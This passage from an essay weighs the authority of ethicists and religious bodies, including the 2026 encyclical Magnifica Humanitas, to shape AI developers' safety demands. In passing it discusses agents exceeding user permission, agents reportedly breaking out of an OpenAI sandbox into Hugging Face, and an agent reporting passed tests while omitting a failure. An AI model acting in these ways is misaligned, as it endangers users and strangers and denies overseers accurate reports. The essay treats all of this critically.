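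Loakman and Lin's results don't cover public involvement. Polls of the British public are a little more relevant. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 66 per cent back close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development. In CaSE's *Public Attitudes to R&D 2025* (2026), 66 per cent wanted the public more involved in deciding what research the country funds, but that question was about research in general. People who tell a pollster they like the idea of involvement may also not attend a meeting about sandboxes.

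Even a perfect survey couldn't settle who is entitled to a say. If every chemist at the plant thought the neighbours should keep quiet, the neighbours' claim to a say would be no weaker, and if 90 per cent of the town voted to close a harmless bakery, the baker could still complain of an injustice. But surveys can supply facts that arguments about entitlement need. For example, a developer who claims that the public has accepted the risks in exchange for the benefits has to explain why more than a quarter of the UK sample thought the exchange a bad one. Surveys can also help predict whether people will go along with a rule, which is legitimacy in Weber's descriptive sense.

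People don't lose their claim to a say by being uninterested in AI, either. The members of the British panel asked for respect for people who would rather not take part. Someone who never wants to answer a poll about AI could still have her savings put at risk if a badly contained model broke into her bank.

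## Do ethicists know something developers do not?

People whom a developer puts at risk can demand a safeguard without having studied ethics. A professional ethicist usually hopes the developer will give her opinion more weight than a neighbour's, because she has thought about moral questions for years. People accept this expectation from a chemist when the question is about chemistry. But philosophers disagree about whether anyone has *moral expertise*, a better than ordinary ability to reach or justify correct moral judgements.

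Suppose a developer asks an ethicist whether to release an agent that sometimes does more than its user allowed. She could give a verdict, such as "Don't release it," or use her skill in argument, perhaps to show him that he is treating a user's silence as permission. She could also tell him what people have already argued about similar cases. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Minnesota ruled on a surgeon whose patient, Anna Mohr, had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, he found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one. He operated skilfully, but the court held that it was battery because she had not consented. Lawyers and ethicists have argued about the limits of permission ever since, and a developer who doesn't know their arguments will probably repeat some of their mistakes.

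The developer can look up the surgeon's case and check the argument about silence himself. He has to trust the ethicist only for the verdict, so the dispute about moral expertise is mostly about verdicts.

### Should a developer take an ethicist's word?

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought it was not their job to tell people what they ought to do. The philosopher Peter Singer (2024) quotes C. D. Broad, who wrote that this was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers". Singer challenged this view in his article *Moral experts* (1972).

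Singer argues in *Writings on an Ethical Life* that moral decisions take a lot of work. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, has to gather information, select what is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and watch for the bias that comes from liking meat. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time to think should therefore reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

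If Singer is right, a developer should treat an ethicist's verdict as evidence, with more or less weight depending on which parts of the work she has been able to do. When the question is whether to release a model, the developer has most of the information and knows better which test results matter. The ethicist is probably better at combining the facts with a moral position, and she has less to gain from an early release. Singer's argument therefore gives them a reason to work together, and much less reason for either to accept the other's conclusion without examining it.

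In *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, Archard (2011) rejects four familiar objections to moral expertise: that moral philosophers disagree too much, that nobody has a clear way to identify the experts, that morality isn't objective enough, and that ordinary people don't follow experts' moral advice. His own objection is that even a developed moral theory rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Similarly, a linguist can describe the rules of English better than most speakers, but if her theory forbids a sentence that nearly all of them find normal, the theory is wrong.

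On this view, a developer may reject a verdict that clashes with what nearly everyone believes about right and wrong. But common sense covers lying to a friend much better than it covers how often an agent may overstep across a million tasks. Dowding describes a view that suits such cases, on which ethical expertise consists of giving a considered response to the new problems that technology creates, without any superior knowledge of what is moral. Others think Archard concedes too little. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, claims to refute his main argument, and *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* (2021) attacks the common compromise that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but judge them no better. If they really understand a problem better, then, other things being equal, they should judge it better too. (When a developer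 has most of the facts, other things aren't equal.)

Archard also thinks philosophers shouldn't want other people to defer to them, because deference is hard to reconcile with autonomy and democracy. The concern about democracy matters more here, because the public would still have no say if an ethicist decided how much danger it has to bear.

Alison Hills (2009) gives a different reason for caution in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. She imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks *moral understanding*, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in a slightly different case. Hills thinks people need this understanding to act well for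 the right reasons and to justify themselves to others. She does not object to taking moral advice, as long as the recipient thinks it through.

A developer who obeys the verdict "Don't release it" may be in Eleanor's position. Suppose that three months later he has a new model that oversteps half as often, and only in files that users can restore. If he never understood the reason for the first verdict, he can't tell whether it covers the new model, and he has to call the ethicist again. So he should ask for her argument as well as her conclusion. But Hills's view is a poor excuse for ignoring a verdict he doesn't understand, because strangers whose bank accounts are at risk care a lot about whether he keeps a dangerous model in its sandbox and hardly at all about whether he understands the moral reasons for doing so.

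Developers also can't easily tell which ethicist to believe. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but they help much less in ethics, because no later event shows that a moral verdict was correct. A company that wants to release a model can therefore look for an ethicist who approves of the release, and outsiders will struggle to show that it chose badly. If the company also has to publish the ethicist's argument, outsiders can at least look for the weak step.

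### Do irrelevant details sway ethicists less?

If moral philosophers are better than other people at reaching moral verdicts, irrelevant details should influence them less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by showing people pairs of moral puzzles in different orders. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected those of other academics and of people outside universities. It even changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, the doctrine of double effect holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them, and 62 per cent of the philosophers accepted it after one order, compared with 46 per cent after the other.

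Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers a better chance to resist in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one story, somebody can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path or, in another version, by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

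People who read the switch story first gave it an average of 3.2, and people who read it second gave it 4.2. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts as equally bad when the switch story came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. The order had just as much effect on people who knew the puzzles, claimed to be experts on them or had a settled opinion beforehand. The researchers made half the participants wait 15 seconds and asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. These people took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

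Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, and the researchers described the same outcomes by either how many people would be saved or how many would die. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the risky response when they read about people being saved, and 79 per cent when they read about people dying. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

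This second study replicated the effect of order on judgements about particular cases, but not on the doctrine of double effect. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five other ways of slanting a moral question, and the results were slightly more favourable to philosophers. Ethicists' judgements again shifted depending on whether a disaster was described in terms of people saved or people dying. In a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, only laypeople's judgements shifted significantly when the question mentioned the fisherman's death rather than the swimmers' rescue. But in reply to a reader, they conceded that the shark result would not survive the usual correction for running several tests at once. Across all five stories, the difference between ethicists and laypeople wasn't statistically significant. Horvath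 and Wiegmann also found no sign of a bias that an earlier study had reported in philosophers, so some results in this literature are unreliable too.

An agent that performs a million tasks a day and stays within its permission in 99.9 per cent of them still oversteps a thousand times a day. Given these findings, an ethicist who reads only the percentage may well give a different verdict from one who reads only the daily count, so the developer should show her both.

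The experiments do less damage to ethicists' arguments. Participants who weren't made to wait typically spent 49 seconds on the first boxcar story, while an ethicist can spend weeks on a report, and her colleagues will look for mistakes in it. In *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, Andow (2015) argues, against critics, that philosophers get enough feedback to improve their intuitions as other experts do. Even so, the experiments give a developer a good reason not to accept an ethicist's first reaction just because of her degree.

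### From judgement to conduct

In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer (2020) found that laypeople associate moral expertise with a virtuous character and concern for others, and think education matters less for it than for other kinds of expertise. If ethicists are moral experts by that standard, they should behave better than their colleagues.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether ethicists behave better than other professors in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments about behaviour such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. They could compare some of the answers with records of what people had done. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue. Sixty per cent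 of the ethicists thought it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 per cent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who had.

Earlier work suggested the same. Schwitzgebel (2012) mentions comparisons of courtesy at conferences and of membership in the Nazi Party. In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They found the same pattern on nearly every issue, though this time ethicists reported eating less meat.

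This shouldn't much bother a developer who wants an ethicist to check an argument, since a doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes. It matters more to a developer who hopes that hiring an ethicist will make the company behave better, because she may see what is wrong with a release and still not object when her manager wants it out by Friday.

Companies sometimes give staff a written code of ethics to influence their conduct. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, affects ethical decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories that called for an ethical decision, and told some participants to take the code into account. The instruction had no observed effect on their decisions. Reading a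 code once is a weak intervention, and the study couldn't show what would happen if a company fired people for breaking the code. The study also predates today's AI agents. But if an ethicist's main product is a page of principles, an AI developer has little reason to expect it to change what its engineers do.

### Who should count as an AI ethicist?

Frank and Klincewicz argue in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* that the people best placed to do this work have doctoral-level training in moral philosophy, have published in respected journals in the field, belong to its professional community, and know enough about AI to apply what they have learned. They admit that the last requirement is especially challenging because it involves so much computer science.

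Frank and Klincewicz want a high bar partly because a low one is easy to abuse. A company can give a public relations specialist the title of AI ethicist. A government or company can also go "ethics shopping", picking and mixing experts' opinions to fit what it already wanted to do. They suspect the British government of this because in 2023 it disbanded its data ethics advisory board and said it preferred to consult advisers from a flexible pool, though they acknowledge they don't know the details of that decision.

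Frank and Klincewicz are philosophers, and their rule would reserve the title for people like them. Requiring a doctorate wouldn't prevent ethics shopping, since philosophers disagree enough for a company to find a qualified one who supports nearly any plan. Frank and Klincewicz also see a danger of excluding people whom AI harms, and they note that over 80 per cent of those who earn philosophy doctorates in the United States are white. It seems more sensible to match the qualification to the task. Judging whether an argument about consent is valid requires training in argument, but a small business owner may need no further qualification to report what a badly designed agent did to the business.

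AI researchers and the public seem to want expertise in AI as well as ethics. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. They asked whose opinions and expertise matter for deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, such as feeling pain. About 330 researchers and 485 members of the public answered this question. The table gives the share who called each group very or extremely important.

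| Whose expertise | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI experts | 77% | 78% |
| Neuroscientists and psychologists | 75% | 73% |
| AI ethics experts | 66% | 77% |
| Philosophers of mind | 58% | 54% |
| Moral philosophers | 48% | 56% |
| The AI system itself | 34% | 48% |
| The public | 32% | 45% |
| Policymakers | 23% | 33% |

The public and the researchers both rated AI ethics experts about 20 points above moral philosophers, although Frank and Klincewicz would recruit AI ethics experts from among moral philosophers. Perhaps people assume that an AI ethics expert understands the machines. The public also rated AI ethics experts as highly as technical experts, but the researchers didn't. These ratings were about whether a machine can feel pain, which is mostly a question about minds, so they are an uncertain guide to whom people would trust on sandboxes or release. Only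 6.2 per cent of the researchers who received the invitation took part.

### Did mixed teams build the safety tools?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people use data systems, argue that ethicists have already proved useful in AI safety. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they claim that the most effective safety tools came almost entirely from teams that mixed computer scientists with social scientists, philosophers, designers and others. Their examples are red-teaming and algorithmic auditing, which tests a system from outside for unjust or dangerous results.

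Red-teaming only partly supports this. By their own account, it comes from cybersecurity, which took it from military exercises. But mixed teams now use it, including OpenAI's outside testers.

The famous audit *Gender Shades* is a better test. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) examined three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Both researchers had trained in computing, but a dermatologist classified the skin types, and the method resembles older studies in which social scientists sent matched black and white applicants to the same landlords. So the claim holds up for this audit if it means that the audit depended on knowledge from outside computer science, but not if it means that a philosopher helped to build it.

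Vallor and Luger's other examples have the same limitation. They blame narrow engineering for seat belts designed around the average man and for devices that misread oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. The engineers lacked knowledge of human bodies, which a physiologist could have supplied. A moral philosopher might have helped by asking whose safety the tests left out, but any woman who drove a car might have asked the same question.

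### Writing for one another

Developers have an older complaint that ethicists mainly address other ethicists. Yudkowsky (2018), who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has spent decades on the dangers of AI, makes it in *Should ethicists be inside or outside a profession?*, an essay first written in 2007. He says that bioethicists write for tenure committees, journalists and foundation directors instead of doctors. Academics, he argues, make ethics slightly counterintuitive because they are paid for originality, whereas a doctor needs to do obvious things well, such as saving lives. He concludes that ethics belongs inside a profession, and that if AI needs special ethical concepts, some AI researchers should take philosophy classes.

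In medicine, *Against ethical experts* (BMJ, 2021) similarly argues that moral theory can introduce philosophical "non-problems" into bedside decisions and obscure what a clinician has learned from knowing the patient.

One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that mathematicians also write mainly for mathematicians, and that most bioethicists work for hospitals, where they advise doctors on particular cases. The comparison with mathematicians is the weaker point, because engineers can often use a theorem written for mathematicians, while people can rarely use a moral theory to decide what to do. The point about hospitals is stronger, if the reader is right about what bioethicists do. Bioethics Today's *A RESPONSE TO*, a reply to an article on bioethicists in the media, uses the distinction between contributory and interactional expertise to separate the skill of producing academic publications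 from that of having a useful conversation with people outside the field. An ethicist can have the first skill without the second, and a developer hiring one should look for someone who can have that conversation.

Yudkowsky also admits that being technically good at AI doesn't make a person good at AI ethics. He wants the same person to have both kinds of knowledge, but they needn't acquire them in the order he suggests. Amanda Askell, for example, took a doctorate in philosophy before she worked on the character of Anthropic's models.

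AI ethicists don't all write for the same colleagues, either. In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe two communities, one worried about present harms such as discrimination and the other about losing control of powerful systems. The two come from different disciplines and have often barely interacted, although both accept that AI risk needs input from many fields. Members of the first community generally thought that AI was very unlikely to get out of control in the foreseeable future. A developer who asks one of them about containment should find out whether she has reconsidered since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because her moral advice will depend on it.

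### Where an ethicist can help with the three demands

An ethicist can help most with demand A, which is for proof before release that a model stays within its permission. Someone has to decide what counts as permission, and engineers can't find the answer by testing. A permission policy for agents needs to settle a question raised by the argument over Anna Mohr's ear. Courts have generally let surgeons do more in an emergency than the patient agreed to. If an agent with permission to fix one file notices that a program is about to delete the customer database, may it step in? An ethicist can set out the arguments and show where the comparison with surgery fails, since a surgeon usually can't wake the patient to ask, while an agent can usually message the user. Measuring how often a model oversteps is a job for engineers, but an ethicist can help decide how low that rate has to be by separating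 harms that users accept for themselves from harms to people who never agreed to anything.

Demand B is for an independent check of containment before a risky test. An ethicist can help decide when such a check is worth the delay and which interests should disqualify a checker. She can also ask whether the test is worth running at all, a question a team can easily forget after a month of preparation. She shouldn't inspect the sandbox herself unless she has separate technical training.

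Demand C would keep graders away from a model's written reasoning, and the disputes about it are nearly all technical. An ethicist is no better placed than anyone else to judge whether grading teaches models to hide their plans, but she can help define deception for the software that monitors the reasoning for it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether misleading someone by saying only true things counts as lying. An agent that reports the three tests it passed and leaves out the fourth has done something very similar, and whoever writes the monitor's instructions has to decide whether to flag it.

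## On what footing can religious bodies address developers?

An ethicist who tells a developer that a release would be wrong expects to have to give an argument. A religious leader may also appeal to scripture or to the authority of his office, but most developers accept neither. To persuade them, he needs reasons that don't depend on his faith.

The most prominent recent attempt by a religious body to address AI developers is *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV published on 25 May 2026. Jeremy Nixon dismissed it, saying the Church doesn't understand AI. Leo conceded part of that charge in his speech at the launch, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), where he said that the Church has no technical answers and doesn't seek to displace experts. He offered "a wisdom concerning the human" instead.

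### What the pope claims to know

In paragraphs 18 to 27 of the encyclical, Leo limits what the Church may claim. Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases these paragraphs in *RTMH*, an often irreverent commentary. In his version, the Church no longer gets to tell the state what to do. It still speaks with moral authority, but it leaves other matters to science and doesn't have all the answers about earthly affairs. In Hobbes's terms, Leo offers developers counsel and has given up any claim to command them.

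Leo said he had listened to scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers before writing. In paragraph 98, he draws on what he learned about the technology, warning that any statement about AI may soon be out of date and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. He describes the systems as "cultivated" more than "built". Olah told the same audience that models are "grown", but this may not be independent corroboration, because the two men may have drawn on the same people. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, an explanation by the newsletter's "resident Catholic", guesses that Anthropic gave the Church some technical background. Even if it did, Leo can rely on facts he learned from others, as anyone can.

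Facts about AI need regular updating, and Leo has at least created a body that could do it. The day after signing the encyclical, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions (Spadaro, 2026, *Magnifica Humanitas*).

The Church also has to justify speaking at all. At the launch, Rowlands (2026, *Address by Anna Rowlands*) acknowledged that some people complain of "unwelcome interference" when the Church discusses social matters. She answered that its mission is to reveal the face of God in history and to accompany humanity towards its true good. This explains why Catholics think the Church should speak, but it doesn't give an atheist at OpenAI a reason to listen.

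ChinaTalk offers a reason the atheist could accept, that the pope isn't trying to sell him anything. Leo makes no money if AI does well, so he meets Olah's request for critics who don't share the laboratories' incentives. A church has its own interests, including its influence and membership. Leo's independence is a good reason to read him, though it doesn't make him right about any particular system.

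The Church also has some experience with industrial change. In his 1891 encyclical on factory workers, *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII condemned employers who wore out people's bodies with excessive labour. He didn't need to know how to run a factory to make that criticism. ChinaTalk credits the encyclical with starting Catholic labour unions and speeding up labour laws in Europe and the United States, but socialist parties and secular unions pushed for many of the same laws, so it is hard to say how much the encyclical achieved.

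Critics may say the Church has no standing to lecture others about the abuse of power. Leo seems to expect this objection. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Leo writes that the Church must face its own legacy of abuse, and he apologises for its slowness to condemn slavery. Rowlands added that the Church must apply the encyclical's principles to itself for them to be credible outside it. An apology doesn't undo what the Church did, but the charge of hypocrisy is weaker if the Church follows its own principles.

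### What Leo says about machines and asks of their makers

In paragraph 99 Leo warns against equating AI with human intelligence. He accepts that these systems often beat people in speed and computing capacity, but he makes several denials:

- They have no experiences, so they feel neither joy nor pain.
- They do not understand what they produce.
- They have no moral conscience and cannot bear responsibility for consequences.
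- Their learning is statistical adaptation, without the inner growth of a person who learns from mistakes and forgiveness.

In paragraphs 104 to 108, according to Mowshowitz's summary, Leo starts from the claim that technology is never morally neutral, because its designers' choices affect what it does. He wants somebody to be responsible at every stage and people to be able to challenge an AI system's decisions. He calls for strong legal frameworks, independent oversight and informed users, and he defends slowing the spread of AI as "responsible care for the human family". He objects to communities having to live under decisions that other people made elsewhere.

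Paragraph 107 is about *alignment*, the attempt to make AI act on human values. Leo thinks alignment isn't enough unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved and hold them to shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he writes, those who control AI will impose their own moral vision, and a more moral AI won't help "if that morality is determined by a few".

Developers get an instruction of their own in paragraph 111, where Leo holds them responsible for all their design choices.

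Someone who supports demand B, an outside check of containment before a risky test, could cite Leo's call for independent oversight, but he doesn't say what the overseers should inspect or when. A supporter of demand A, proof that a model stays within its permission, could also cite him, since such proof is one way of taking responsibility for a design, but he is no more specific there. He asks for nothing like demand C, which would keep graders away from a model's written reasoning. By staying this general, he avoids technical mistakes but asks for little that anyone could check.

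He is much more specific about war. He writes that it isn't permissible to let artificial systems make lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions, and that a particular person must answer for each potentially lethal decision. An inspector could check whether an army complies by finding out whether a named officer approved each strike.

Leo's demand that AI decisions not be opaque is harder to meet. Mowshowitz objects that nobody could meet it for an AI or a human mind, so it amounts to a ban on letting AI decide. Paragraph 98 supports the objection, since Leo admits there that the internal processes of these systems remain unknown. A weaker version would still be useful. If a model rejects a woman's loan application, she can't read the network's numbers, but the bank can show her what data it used and have a person reconsider the case. Courts similarly review human decisions without examining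 the decision-maker's brain.

### Does paragraph 99 need an argument?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, called the encyclical "a punt of the highest order" because of its "axiomatic denial of AI cognition". Mowshowitz, who quotes him at length, agrees and thinks most of paragraph 99 consists of claims that are far from obvious and that Leo barely argues for. Santa Clara University's *Do you think you understand AI consciousness* also mentions critics who fault Leo for not engaging with the case that models may be or become conscious.

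The order of the paragraphs strengthens the objection. Leo writes in paragraph 98 that nobody knows how these systems represent things internally, then in paragraph 99 that the systems do not understand what they produce. If their internals are as mysterious as he says, it is hard to see how he can rule out understanding.

ChinaTalk replies that Leo isn't dodging anything, but stating a clear position that follows from what the Church teaches about the human soul. This makes the two paragraphs consistent, because someone who thinks that real understanding requires a soul can conclude that a network lacks understanding without inspecting it. But a developer who doesn't share that belief gets no reason to accept the conclusion. The reply works well as a defence of what Catholics may believe, but it leaves paragraph 99 without support when the audience is engineers.

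At the launch, Olah described findings that are hard to reconcile with paragraph 99. He said his team had found evidence of introspection in AI models, as well as internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He added that he didn't know what this meant. A state functionally mirrors fear if it does some of what fear does in an animal, whether or not the model feels anything. For example, a model might have an internal state that grows stronger when a user threatens the model and makes its next answers more cautious.

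Ball thought that Olah had flatly contradicted the encyclical. Mowshowitz saw no inherent contradiction, since a model can have a state that functions like joy without having a soul. Mowshowitz seems right about joy and pain, because Olah never claimed that models feel them. Leo's statement that AI "merely" imitates some functions of human intelligence is harder to defend. A parrot imitates speech without having anything inside that resembles a sentence, whereas Olah was reporting resemblances inside the models. Olah's speech gave no experimental details, and a company's co-founder has some interest in making its product sound remarkable, so his remarks are a reason to look into the question, as he suggested.

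The Vatican itself treated the matter as open that day. In *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*, Czerny (2026) said that whether advanced AI systems can have consciousness or conscience is a serious question that deserves further study and remains "open to various interpretations". A Catholic who disagrees with paragraph 99 can cite the speech, though it has less authority than an encyclical.

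Other critics are more concerned with what AI might do than with what it is. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* complains that Leo never mentions artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at nearly any mental task) or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. It points out that an earlier document, *Antiqua et Nova*, discussed both. That document also began by distinguishing human intelligence from AI (Vatican, 2025), so the distinction doesn't prevent the Church from discussing catastrophe. One of Transformer's readers suggested that the head of an AI company would much rather be lectured on water consumption than face a demand that no frontier model be released without independent evaluation.

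Mowshowitz blames the omission on paragraph 99, and Leo may well have reasoned that way. But a machine doesn't need to understand anything to be dangerous. A chess program that feels nothing still beats its owner, and the case against OpenAI's sandbox in July was equally strong whether or not the agents that escaped it had experiences. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, in the religious magazine First Things, makes a similar complaint, that Leo sidesteps a digital "other" that isn't sentient as we are but can manipulate us better than any person could.

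### Which demands fall if paragraph 99 is wrong?

A false premise brings down a demand only if no other good reason supports it. Leo's demands differ a lot in this respect.

| What Leo wants | What it takes from paragraph 99 | If that paragraph is false |
|---|---|---|
| People should see a chatbot's friendship as an illusion | Nearly everything | It falls, though a warning about dependence remains |
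| No machine should decide to kill | The claim that machines can't judge right and wrong | It stands for as long as nobody can hold a machine to account |
| A person should answer for what an AI system decides | The claim that machines can't bear responsibility | It stands, because people still choose to use the system |
| Independent bodies should oversee AI | Nothing | It stands, with more to oversee |
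| Developers should answer for their designs | Nothing | It stands |

Even the demand about friendship suggests a useful rule. In ChinaTalk's view, Leo would support requiring chatbots to sometimes remind users that they aren't talking to a human. That would be sensible even if chatbots had feelings, because they still wouldn't be human.

Paragraph 107 needs a closer look, since it is Leo's most direct challenge to how developers work. Its argument goes roughly like this:

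1. A few people choose the values that guide the most widely used AI systems.
2. Those values affect what a great many other people read and how institutions treat them.
3. A few people shouldn't settle such a matter for everyone else without open discussion and shared standards.

None of these steps requires a claim about a machine's inner life. Candidates can object to an exam board's marking scheme if two examiners wrote it in secret, even though a marking scheme has no inner life.

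If models do understand what they produce, step 2 becomes stronger, because a model that understands a value can apply it to cases its makers never thought of. Step 1 might become weaker, because a model with real moral understanding could reason to conclusions its makers reject, and the few would then no longer fully determine its morality. But they would still choose its training and could retrain it if they disliked its conclusions. Outsiders would also have trouble telling a moral insight from a malfunction, which is a reason for more discussion.

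If models have feelings, the all-affected principle may give them a say too, since few decisions affect a model more than the choice of its character. Leo's argument would then be incomplete, because he considers only human communities, but his objection to rule by a few would still stand.

The better objections to paragraph 107 concern step 3. Leo wants politics to be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating" so that communities can take part. Mowshowitz calls this standard obstructionism that holds up useful technology and helps no one. He has a point about delay, since patients are worse off when a good diagnostic tool arrives a year late. But paragraph 107 is about who chooses a model's values, and a developer can let others take part in that choice without delaying every product that uses the model.

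People also disagree about the shared standards of social justice. Leo condemns abortion and euthanasia in the same encyclical, and many people who want fairer AI disagree with him on both. A critic could add that 133 cardinals elected Leo, so a few people determine Catholic morality too. Leo can answer that he is asking for a discussion and isn't claiming the right to settle it. People can also leave the Church, but they may be unable to avoid AI if their bank or hospital uses it.

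Anthropic has met part of the demand. In January 2026 it published a constitution of about 30,000 words that sets out the values it wants its model Claude to have, so anyone can argue about them. But the company still decides what it says. ChinaTalk takes Leo to mean that Anthropic should not rely only on Amanda Askell to work on Claude's morals, and should collect views from many parts of society, however slow that is.

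### How the American bishops wrote about the bomb

At the launch, Leo compared AI with nuclear energy and said AI must be "disarmed". Catholic bishops had faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to judge weapons they could neither build nor test. They adopted a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), by 238 votes to 9 (United States Catholic Conference, 1983). They described themselves as "teachers, not technicians".

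The bishops warned readers that not every statement in the letter had the same moral authority. They claimed the most for universal moral principles, such as the immunity of non-combatants. They claimed less when they applied those principles to particular policies, because the facts could change and people of good will could interpret them differently. Catholics had to take these applications seriously but were free to disagree. The bishops' own example was "no first use", a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Simplified, their reasoning was:

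1. It is always wrong to kill innocent civilians intentionally, or to do damage out of proportion to a legitimate aim.
2. A nuclear war that starts small is unlikely to stay small.
3. Nobody should start one, and NATO should therefore move towards a policy of no first use.

A Catholic who accepted the principle in step 1 could doubt the prediction in step 2 and reject the policy in step 3 without defying the Church.

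Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, did doubt the prediction. He criticised the bishops in a *Commentary* essay, "Bishops, Statesmen and Other Strategists", which he later described in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* as an attack on the confusions in a strategy that had dominated the West for twenty years. Supporters of that strategy held that the West had to threaten to annihilate society in the East to deter any Soviet nuclear attack, even though carrying out the threat would also end society in the West. Wohlstetter thought the bishops had absorbed too much of this thinking. He believed greater precision would let armies destroy military targets with fewer and smaller nuclear weapons, and increasingly with ordinary explosives. He also thought a threat works badly if everyone knows nobody would carry it out, which was a problem for the bishops because they conditionally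 accepted deterrence while condemning nearly every use of the weapons.

Nobody has fought a limited nuclear war, so neither side could cite experience. The bishops put the burden of proof on those who said such a war could stay limited. That seems fair given how disastrous a mistake would be, but it doesn't show that Wohlstetter was wrong. If he was right, the bishops would have had to reconsider no first use, but not their ban on killing civilians. Wohlstetter shared their horror of bombing innocent people and used it to argue for precision.

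The bishops' method has two weaknesses. Nearly everybody already accepted their principles, so these gave governments less guidance than the applications did, despite carrying more authority. A religious body could also escape any refutation by calling a claim a mere application after someone disproves it. The bishops reduced this danger by marking their applications in advance and discussing drafts with critics before they voted. Popes don't normally publish drafts of encyclicals, so Leo had no similar chance to hear from Ball.

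Leo could have used the same distinction in paragraph 99. The Church can teach with full authority the principle that every human being has a dignity which doesn't depend on performance. He could have added that whether a network understands the sentences it writes depends at least partly on disputed evidence. A bishop who supported the three sample demands could sort them the same way. His principle would be that nobody may expose strangers to grave danger without reasonable safeguards. Demand B would be an application of that principle, which he should drop if outside checks leaked hacking tools. He should claim very little authority for demand C, because it depends almost entirely on evidence about training.

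### Speaking to believers and speaking to everyone

The bishops wrote mainly for Catholics but also hoped to contribute to the public debate. They could ask more of Catholics. A Catholic engineer at OpenAI has reasons within his faith to treat a principle taught by the pope as binding, whereas an atheist colleague can judge it only by the quality of the argument.

Much religious guidance about AI is for believers alone. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints tells members in its handbook that AI can't replace divine inspiration, according to an Associated Press story in The Indian Express. Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* describes a dispute among Orthodox Jews over an app that uses AI to help people study Torah. Netanel Wiederblank, who teaches at Yeshiva University's rabbinical school, said that AI shouldn't resolve rabbinic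 debates. Neither rule requires anything of developers such as OpenAI, so they would have no good reason to object that the speakers had never trained a model.

Speaking to believers can still affect developers, because some believers work for them. About 18 per cent of the world's population is Catholic, according to ChinaTalk. Leo writes that researchers must take responsibility for the moral implications of their work. If enough Catholic engineers refused to run a test without an outside check, their employer might notice sooner than if the pope wrote to its board. But an engineer couldn't honestly tell a Catholic colleague that the Church requires demand C. Ascension Press' *The Challenge of Peace* reproduces the bishops' quotation from the Second Vatican Council that nobody may claim the Church's authority for his own opinion on questions like these.

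Philosophers disagree about what reasons a religious body may give for a law that binds everyone. John Rawls thought that citizens owe one another reasons that all of them could reasonably accept, at least when they decide basic questions of justice and the constitution. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), he allowed people to bring religious reasons into political debate at any time, provided that in due course they also give suitable public reasons. He thought that Martin Luther King's civil rights movement had met this condition. He considered giving public reasons a moral duty that courts should not enforce.

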